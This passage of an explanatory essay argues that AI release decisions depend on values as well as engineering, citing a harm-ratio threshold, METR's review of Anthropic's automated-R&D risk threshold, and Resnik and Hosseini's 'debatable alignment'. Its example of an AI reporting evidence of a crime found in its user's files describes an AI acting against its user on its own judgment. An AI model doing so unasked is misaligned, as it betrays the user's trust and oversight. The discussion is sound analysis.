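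The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do *L* times as much harm as needlessly holding back a safe one. A developer should then hold the model back whenever the chance that it is unsafe is above 1/(1 + *L*), which is 10 per cent if *L* is 9 and 0.1 per cent if *L* is 999. Engineers can try to estimate this chance, but *L* depends on how much people value the benefits they would lose, the lives at risk and perhaps future generations. A company that sets *L* by itself decides for everyone else how much these things matter.

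In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Whether they had crossed it was a question of measurement, unlike where to put the threshold or whether a "low" risk of catastrophe was a good enough reason to carry on.

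Even the definition of success in alignment depends on values. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini add a third category, "debatable alignment", to alignment and misalignment. People disagree, for instance, about whether an AI that finds evidence of a crime in its user's files should report it. Engineers could make a model do either reliably, but better training would not settle which it should do.

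Values in turn need engineering before they can have an effect. A legislature could prohibit AI models with more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but if Jurkovic and colleagues are right about the current state of testing, nobody could tell whether a model met that limit.
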